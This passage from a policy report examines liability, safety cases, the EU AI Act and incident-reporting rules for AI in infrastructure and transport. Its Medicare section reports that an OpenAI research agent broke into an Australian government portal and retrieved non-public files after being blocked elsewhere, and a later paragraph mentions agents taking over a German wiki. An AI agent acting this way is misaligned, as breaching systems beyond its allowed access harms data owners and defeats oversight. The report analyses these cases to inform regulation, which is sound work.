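| Product liability | 2,000 or 7,000 | 10,000 | Yes, if a court would see the missing precaution as a defect |
| Strict liability | 7,000 | 10,000 | Yes |

Under negligence, a court can compare the precaution's 2,000 cost with the 5,000 saving, a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company that takes the precaution has been careful, so victims bear the remaining 5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company bears that remaining harm. Under product liability, the outcome depends on whether a court would still find the system defective despite the precaution.

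Now suppose the precaution is a careful review of near misses, which leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. If courts can never tell whether the company did the review, a negligent company pays nothing and saves 2,000 by skipping it. If courts detect a skipped review with probability *q*, skipping it costs the company an expected 10,000*q*, so the company does the review only if *q* is above 20%. Strict liability gives the right incentive at any *q*, because the court does not need to know about the review.

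The table assumes that a negligent company pays whenever a loss occurs. A court might instead ask whether the precaution would have prevented this particular loss. Since the precaution halves the risk, there is a 50% chance that it would have, so a claimant who has to show that prevention was more likely than not would narrowly fail. Records of what the system detected could show whether the precaution would have worked.

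In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that strict liability also gives a company a reason to run a dangerous service less often, because the company pays for the harm that remains after every sensible precaution. But strict liability fails when the company cannot pay for all the harm. If the company in the example had only 3 million, the precaution would reduce its expected payments by 1,500, which is less than the precaution costs. Compulsory insurance can solve this problem if the insurer checks for precautions and charges careful companies less.

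### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

EU member states must apply new product liability rules from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product, whether a company installs it in a machine or supplies it over the internet. The developer counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially.

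The injured person must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but the directive makes each of the last two easier to prove:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that people can understand, while protecting trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm. A missing log counts if the law required the product to keep one.
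- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The directive mentions machine learning as a possible source of this difficulty, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that they face it.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Several provisions fit learned systems unusually well. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise later from its updates or from the product's continued learning. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if poor security made the product defective. As far as payment is concerned, these rules resolve much of Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines.

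A defence remains for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict it. The developer in the reflection case might try this defence but would probably struggle, because engineers have long known that reflections can confuse cameras, even if nobody had tested that particular shop sign.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves, so the directive would not normally cover a false benefit debt. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* specifies that the new rules apply only to products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, so the 1985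 law will govern many accidents for years. An older system may come under the new rules if it is substantially updated, because the directive then treats it as a new product.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The directive also leaves a gap where the operator is at fault. If a bus company neglects its sensors, the cyclist's claim against it is for negligence, unless national law makes the company strictly liable. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's harmful output.

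In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Under the proposal, claimants would still have had to establish fault. Its withdrawal matters most to people with claims against operators and to those who suffer discrimination or financial loss because of an AI system. They now depend on 27 different national laws and on more specific rights, such as compensation for breaches of data protection law.

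### The Autopilot verdict in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he suffered serious injuries.

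Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the car's design was defective in three ways: Autopilot operated on a road it was not suited to, it did not keep the driver attentive enough, and the automatic brakes did not respond to objects outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) gives the company's side. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and Florida law requires juries to judge a design by what was technically possible when the company made it.

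In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with both claimants.

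Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

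*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed by business groups, argues that the verdict will discourage safety features, because a carmaker that adds one could be liable for leaving out others. It also points out that brakes that respond to objects beside the road would sometimes stop a car needlessly and could cause a rear-end collision. The worry about discouraging safety features is reasonable in principle, since a carmaker pays for the injuries a feature causes but cannot charge for all the injuries it prevents. It is weaker for a convenience feature that may encourage drivers to look away, since the evidence on supervision makes such inattention foreseeable.

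Tesla has a stronger case against the punitive damages than against the compensation. It argues that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct about as bad as manslaughter, and that a state appeals court refused to allow them in an earlier Autopilot case on very similar evidence. The compensation is easier to defend because it is shared between an inattentive driver and a company that could have done more to keep him attentive.

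The new European rules would treat such a crash differently. Under the directive, foreseeable misuse includes a user's lack of concentration, and warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. If a court found the car defective, a bystander's family could claim full compensation from the manufacturer even if the driver was also at fault. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The family would be unlikely to receive punitive damages, which most European countries do not award.

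### Paying without finding fault first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person, who does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is liable, such as the developer. If the car's owner failed to install a critical safety update, the insurer must still pay a bystander but may be able to recover the money from the owner. The rule is untested because ministers have not yet authorised any self-driving cars.

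This shifts the dispute over defects to parties better able to handle it. An insurer has lawyers, engineers and data from many accidents, and can wait two years for the result, while the cyclist needs money for rent in the meantime. The rule improves the developer's incentives only if insurers pursue their claims, which they may not bother to do for small losses.

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and similar treaties, the operator of a nuclear power station is strictly liable for an accident, and victims generally cannot sue its suppliers, an arrangement called channelling. The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee, and many countries cap its liability. Japan has no cap, so the power company TEPCO was liable for all the compensation owed after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The total has since passed 10 trillion yen, which TEPCO could pay only with state support.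 Under Japan's nuclear liability law, General Electric and the other reactor suppliers owed the victims nothing.

Channelling liability to the operator would suit a waterworks that runs one company's AI model on another company's controller, because residents would know whom to sue. But the developer may control the most useful precautions, and it has little financial reason to take them if the operator cannot recover money from it or require better testing by contract.

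Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has covered injuries from accidents regardless of fault. It pays for treatment and normally replaces 80% of lost earnings, using general taxes and levies on employers, workers and motorists. In return, injured people cannot sue for compensation, although they can still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct. A cyclist hit by a driverless bus there could claim without knowing anything about its software. The scheme does not cover property damage, a false debt or a business's losses in a power cut.

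### Limits on what utilities pay for power cuts

Electricity companies often owe much less than the losses their failures cause. The approved terms of many American utilities exclude liability for ordinary negligence, so a customer has to prove gross negligence. Even a grossly negligent company may not have to pay everyone it harms. New York courts found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent over the city's 1977 blackout, during which Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building. In 1985 the state's highest court rejected his claim against the company because his landlord, not Strauss, was its customer for the lighting there. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits.

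Texas protects its grid operator more completely. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that ERCOT, the non-profit that runs most of the state's grid, has the same immunity from lawsuits as a government body. The ruling blocked claims against ERCOT by families of people who died in the February 2021 blackouts.

There are sensible reasons to limit how much a utility must pay for a blackout. A blackout can affect millions of people at once, so full compensation could bankrupt a utility that has to keep operating, and customers would pay for it through their bills. A factory owner also knows better than the utility how much an hour without power would cost, and can buy a generator. That reasoning is less persuasive for someone who depends on a ventilator at home and cannot afford a backup supply.

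Limits on liability also weaken the incentive to take precautions. If the company in the earlier example had to pay only 1 million of a 10 million loss, the precaution would save it 500 a year and still cost 2,000. A regulator that accepts such a limit therefore has to require the precaution directly.

The new EU directive treats electricity as a product and bars member states from limiting what a manufacturer owes under it. This may help people who lose appliances to a voltage surge. Germany's Federal Court of Justice already allowed such a claim against a network operator in 2014, under the earlier directive. The new directive probably does little for people whose power goes off, because it covers defective electricity rather than an absence of it. In Britain, network companies owe fixed payments for long power cuts, usually without proof of fault. The sums are modest and do not reflect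 a household's actual losses.

### Does paying without blame weaken care or hide the truth?

The incentive example suggests that strict liability still gives a company reason to be careful, even though it pays the same whether or not it was at fault, because each accident it prevents saves it the full cost. Carelessness is a greater risk under schemes that spread the cost across everyone. If the cyclist's compensation comes from general taxes, or if the insurer charges every bus company the same premium, a precaution that costs 2,000 saves the company nothing.

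Evidence from motor insurance is mixed on whether limiting liability leads to more accidents. In 2001 Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found more fatal accidents in American states that had limited drivers' right to sue and required each driver's own insurer to pay for that driver's injuries. David Loughran of the RAND Corporation studied similar laws the same year and found no effect on driving or accidents. Drivers also risk dying in a crash, which gives them a reason to be careful that a software company lacks. It therefore matters more for a software company that its premiums or levies rise with the harm its systems cause.

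Victims may also want to know what happened, and they won't learn that from an insurer's cheque. They often don't learn it from a lawsuit either, because companies can settle. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report from China, describes a California lawsuit over a driver who died in 2023 when his Tesla hit a fire engine with Autopilot on. Tesla settled before a jury could hear the case, and the terms are confidential.

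The Florida trial brought evidence into the open only after years of argument. Electrek reports that Tesla told the claimants certain crash data did not exist, that an independent researcher recovered it, and that the judge later penalised the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Few injured people could afford to pursue such evidence, and they should not have to wait for it before they can pay for treatment.

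A better answer is to have one body pay and another investigate. Uber reached a settlement with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash in Tempe. The NTSB carried on investigating and published its findings more than a year later. In New Zealand, patients usually cannot sue a doctor for compensation, but they can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate and publish the findings. A no-fault scheme for driverless buses could work the same way. An insurer would pay the cyclist promptly, and independent investigators would keep the power to obtain the logs.

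## What should operators have to prove, and to whom?

Compensation comes after someone has lost money or been hurt. Regulators can act earlier by requiring companies to show that a system is safe before they use it and to report what goes wrong afterwards. In several dangerous industries, companies must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms in 1992, four years after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

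### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. The route is 3 kilometres long, and the shuttle would run only in daylight and above freezing, at up to 25 km/h. The main claim in the safety case is that, within these limits, the shuttle will injure people no more often than a carefully driven minibus would.

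A driving record alone could not prove this. If such a minibus injures someone once per million kilometres, the shuttle would have to cover about 3 million kilometres without an injury to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. At 36,000 kilometres a year, that would take 83 years. The developer therefore divides the main claim into smaller ones that it can test.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
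|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle can stop for a pedestrian | It needs 11.5 metres to stop and detects people at least 20 metres away | 3,000 track tests with dummies, in sun and rain, without a miss | Someone steps out from behind a parked van |
| It stops safely if a sensor fails | It compares its sensors with one another and stops if they disagree | Engineers covered or disconnected each sensor in turn | Dirt affects two sensors in the same way, so they still agree |
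| Remote staff can help a stuck shuttle | One person supports five shuttles | Timed exercises, including one in which all five called at once | A power cut also disables the mobile network |

The stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 25 km/h (6.9 metres per second), with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 11.5 metres, made up of 3.5 metres before the brakes act and 8 metres of braking.

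The dummy tests only partly support the claim. If p is the chance that the shuttle misses a dummy, the chance of 3,000 tests without a miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The tests are good evidence that the shuttle misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000, but only for dummies in conditions like those on the track.

This safety case fails as it stands because delivery drivers park vans outside the hospital, and a child could step out from behind one six metres ahead of the shuttle. More tests with dummies would not help, because the shuttle could detect the child at once and still hit her. The town could ban parking there, or the developer could limit the shuttle to 12 km/h on that stretch so that it could stop in about 3.5 metres. Either change needs its own evidence. For the parking ban, this could include a record of how often drivers ignore it.

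### Who reviews the case, and what an update changes

The developer usually writes most of a safety case because it knows the software best, and the operator adds details of the route, maintenance and staffing. Someone who did not build the system should then look for mistakes in it. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires an independent assessment, although the assessor can work for the same company if the project team has no authority over them. Britain's offshore rules go further and prohibit anyone from operating a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

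A safety case that is poorly reviewed can do more harm than having none. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote and checked it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the danger is general, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A partial remedy is to write down what would defeat each claim and pay the reviewer to look for it.

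A software update can invalidate the evidence for a claim. If the developer installs a new model for detecting pedestrians, the 3,000 tests no longer apply to the software driving the shuttle, and someone has to repeat them. The tests remain valid if the update changes only the timetable display. For each update, the developer should list the claims that depend on the changed part, retest those, try the update on one shuttle and keep the old version ready to restore. UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to new cars, requires a carmaker to have a process for managing updates and to return to the approval authority if an update could affect the approval. Repairs need retesting too, as most of the violations behind the school bus inquiry into Waymo came after the company had deployed a fix.

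### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require a safety case by that name, but it requires similar evidence for systems it classes as high-risk. For infrastructure, the classification depends on four questions:

1. Is the software AI? Programs that only follow rules written by people are outside the Act.
2. Does it work in a listed area? These are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Waste water is not on the list.
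3. Is it a safety component?
4. Does it do something so minor, such as a narrow procedural task, that it poses no significant risk? The developer can then exempt it, but must document the reasons.

The third question is the hardest, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the answer. A safety component is now one that prevents or reduces risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

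The learned pump controller that emptied the firefighting reserve shows why that last condition matters. Its developer decides its intended purpose and could sell it as a way to save electricity. But a failure could leave a town without water during a fire, so the controller should count as a safety component. The developer might still object that the pumps cannot run without a controller, because an explanatory passage in the 2024 Act describes safety components in infrastructure as things that protect it but are not needed for it to function, such as a water pressure monitor. The new wording favours the broader reading, though no court has yet ruled on it.

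The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online summary of the law, gives transport as its example of critical infrastructure, but the transport area listed in the law is road traffic, which covers systems such as AI that controls traffic signals. Cars, trains, ships and aircraft mostly come under their own safety laws instead, which the EU will amend to include similar requirements. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery into this group.

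### Human oversight and the division of duties

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
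- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The Act uses the words "provider" and "deployer" for what are roughly the developer and the operator. It gives them separate duties.

| | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess risks, check training data, test the system, document it and declare that it complies | Assign supervisors who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
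| During use | Monitor how the system performs after sale | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and check that the data fed into it is suitable |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Correct or withdraw the system and report serious incidents | Stop using the system if it presents a risk, and tell the developer and the authorities |

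A developer whose design makes oversight impossible has not met its duty, even if the manual contains a warning. The operator's duty includes training any employee who is given a stop button. Dividing the duties this way also helps with tracing, because the developer must use the instructions to pass on what it knows to the people who will supervise the system.

The Act gives infrastructure several exemptions. Developers of most high-risk systems must register them in a largely public EU database, but infrastructure systems go into national registers, presumably to avoid helping attackers. Infrastructure operators do not have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and people affected by these systems have no right under the Act to an explanation of a decision. Denying that right is sensible for a controller that adjusts water pressure, but not for one that chooses which district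 loses power in a shortage.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's 2026 regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. A system already on sale by then can stay in use, and its developer can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the developer does not significantly change the design. Utilities keep equipment for decades, so developers have a reason to sell early and then avoid improving the design.

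Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" by delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. She thinks these requirements are too demanding and that the delay leaves this unresolved. People who want earlier protection can also object to the delay, but for the opposite reason: a utility that installs a learned controller in 2026 has no duty under the Act to show that anyone can oversee it.

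### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent law, so what an operator must prove depends on the sector. The FAA approves an aircraft's design before the aircraft carries passengers. Carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and the federal regulator intervenes afterwards. A power company that breaks a mandatory reliability standard can be fined more than $1 million a day.

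Water companies face much less scrutiny. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Three states and two industry groups challenged this in court, and in October the agency withdrew the requirement. The attack on the pumping station near Aliquippa came the next month. Such inspections are meant to catch problems like default passwords, though an inspector might not have reached that station in time.

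In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a framework of roles and responsibilities for AI across all critical infrastructure sectors. An advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia helped develop it. The framework recommends duties for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. For example, it recommends that operators account for AI in their cybersecurity, protect customers' data and be open about where they use AI.

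President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the board's creation in January 2025, and the department ended the terms of its advisory committee members the same week. The framework was voluntary, so the new administration had nothing to repeal. Companies can still follow it, but nobody checks whether they do.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and NIST has been preparing a version for critical infrastructure. Voluntary guidance can in effect become mandatory if a regulator, an insurer or a court treats it as the measure of reasonable care. A small water company without specialists may find the framework useful either way, but a company that wants to save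 money can ignore it while it remains voluntary.

Pendleton and colleagues propose a resilience agenda for American infrastructure in their Carnegie study of December 2026. They draw on established practice for reducing the risks of new technology and address their recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations. They stress that power and water utilities are coming to rely on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore hinder a utility's recovery by disabling the AI it uses for that work, unless the utility can recover without AI.

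Their main argument for acting now is that reversing a mistake may become difficult and too expensive once utilities have built AI into their operations, whereas the current investment boom is strong enough to pay for resilience measures. This is plausible for equipment that lasts for decades. It also counts against the EU's delay, which gives utilities another 16 months to install systems before the requirements apply. But companies racing to expand during the boom have little reason to slow down for a voluntary measure that their competitors can skip.

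### The Medicare portal breach

Approval before use covers systems that somebody plans to use in a service, but a service can also be breached by an AI agent it never bought or approved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026 and retrieved public and non-public files.

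| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
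| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. The company reported that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and criticised the delay and how OpenAI had sent the notice.

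The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* similarly found the timing and method of the disclosure "inadequate", though it called OpenAI's later cooperation constructive. Nine of the 92 days passed inside the government, and the review also criticised the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks rather than an incident like this.

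The review recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents with fixed deadlines. In November the government announced that it would go ahead, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune, 2026). White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers of the most advanced models would also have to assess risks and let third parties evaluate their models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

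### What companies must report, and when

Existing reporting rules differ in what triggers a report, how long a company has and what the public learns.

| | US aviation accidents | US automated-vehicle crashes | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious injury or substantial damage, and listed incidents such as a flight control failure | A crash on a public road if the system was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before it | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |
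| Deadline | Immediately, with a written report on an accident within 10 days | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for many minor ones | 15 days after the company becomes aware, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure disruption |
| What the public learns | The NTSB publishes its findings | NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold some details | The report goes to a national authority, with no general duty to publish it |

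The AI Act sets its shortest reporting deadline for infrastructure disruptions, but only irreversible ones qualify. Spain's grid was back within a day of the 2025 blackout, so a company could argue that even a disruption on that scale was reversible. The reporting duty also depends on the high-risk classification, so it will have little practical effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

None of the three would have helped much with the Medicare breach, which injured nobody and interrupted no service. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but to European officials, not to the Australian agency whose files the agent had read. A better reporting trigger would include any case in which a system gets past a limit on what it may do, whether or not it causes damage.

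A deadline of 15 days from awareness would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. It would not have affected the 54 days before that. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that organisations using agents should assume they cannot see such behaviour without dedicated monitoring. A reporting rule therefore needs to include a duty to monitor, because otherwise the companies that monitor least will have the least to report.

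Aviation also collects reports of errors that hurt nobody. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This works because people gain something by reporting. An engineer who noticed an agent in a government portal would have a similar reason to report it if the law protected them.

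### Rules that ask too much of supervisors

Critics can object that all these rules depend on supervision that people cannot deliver, and this objection is strongest against Article 14. A developer must make oversight possible and an operator must appoint trained people, but the Act does not expressly require either to measure how often those people catch an error. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since doctors with AI training still followed bad advice in the Pakistan experiment.

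Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 adjusts oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and surroundings, so a grid controller that acts within milliseconds could comply through limits that engineers set beforehand, while people monitor its performance over hours or days. The required stop button need not cut the power either, because the system has to halt in a safe state, which for a grid might mean handing over to a simpler controller. This reading is sensible, but companies need technical standards to confirm it, and the lateness of those standards is one reason for the delay.

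Safety cases deal with the objection better because they require evidence that a supervisor will react. If Uber had written one before the Tempe crash, it would have had to support the claim that its supervisors watch the road. Its own record of 18 supervisors breaking the phone policy in under a year would have been evidence against that claim. For the shuttle, no safety claim about pedestrians depends on the remote staff.

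The American frameworks set no requirements for supervisors. Incident reports require little of supervisors, but they can show how often supervision fails if they record what the supervisor knew and how long the supervisor had to act.

### Operators that grade themselves

The other objection is that companies judge their own work. Developers write their own safety cases. Under the AI Act, the developer of an infrastructure system checks its own compliance and needs no outside approval. American carmakers certify their own cars, and even in aviation, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Companies also usually decide whether an event must be reported as an incident. Nolan (2026) reports that in another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had revealed it.

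Companies may also be less ready than their paperwork suggests. RAND, an American research organisation, cites a Deloitte survey of companies already adopting AI in which only one in five said they had a "mature model for governance of autonomous agents". Because the companies rated themselves, the true share could be lower.

A regulator can rely on a developer's knowledge without letting the developer choose the examiner. The usual argument for self-assessment is that nobody else knows enough to do it. PM&C's review accepts that developers know best what their models can do, and a regulator with a handful of engineers cannot repeat a developer's tests. Authorities also have some power to enforce self-assessment under the AI Act. They can demand the documents and fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the high-risk rules.

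Direct evidence that licensing or safety cases prevent accidents with autonomous systems does not yet exist. Commercial flying became far safer under strict licensing, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Better evidence comes from other kinds of regulation:

- **Inspections.** California's workplace safety agency chose some dangerous workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson found in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar ones, with no detectable loss of jobs.
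- **Public reporting.** Massachusetts water utilities above a certain size had to start mailing customers a yearly report on water quality. Bennear and Olmstead found in 2008 that their violations of drinking water rules fell by 30% to 44%.
- **Audits.** In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

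A learned controller is harder to inspect than a chimney, so these effects may differ in size. But the incentives are much the same. An assessor who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. For the shuttle, the regulator could choose the assessor, pay the fee from a levy on all developers, and have a second engineer repeat a few of the tests.
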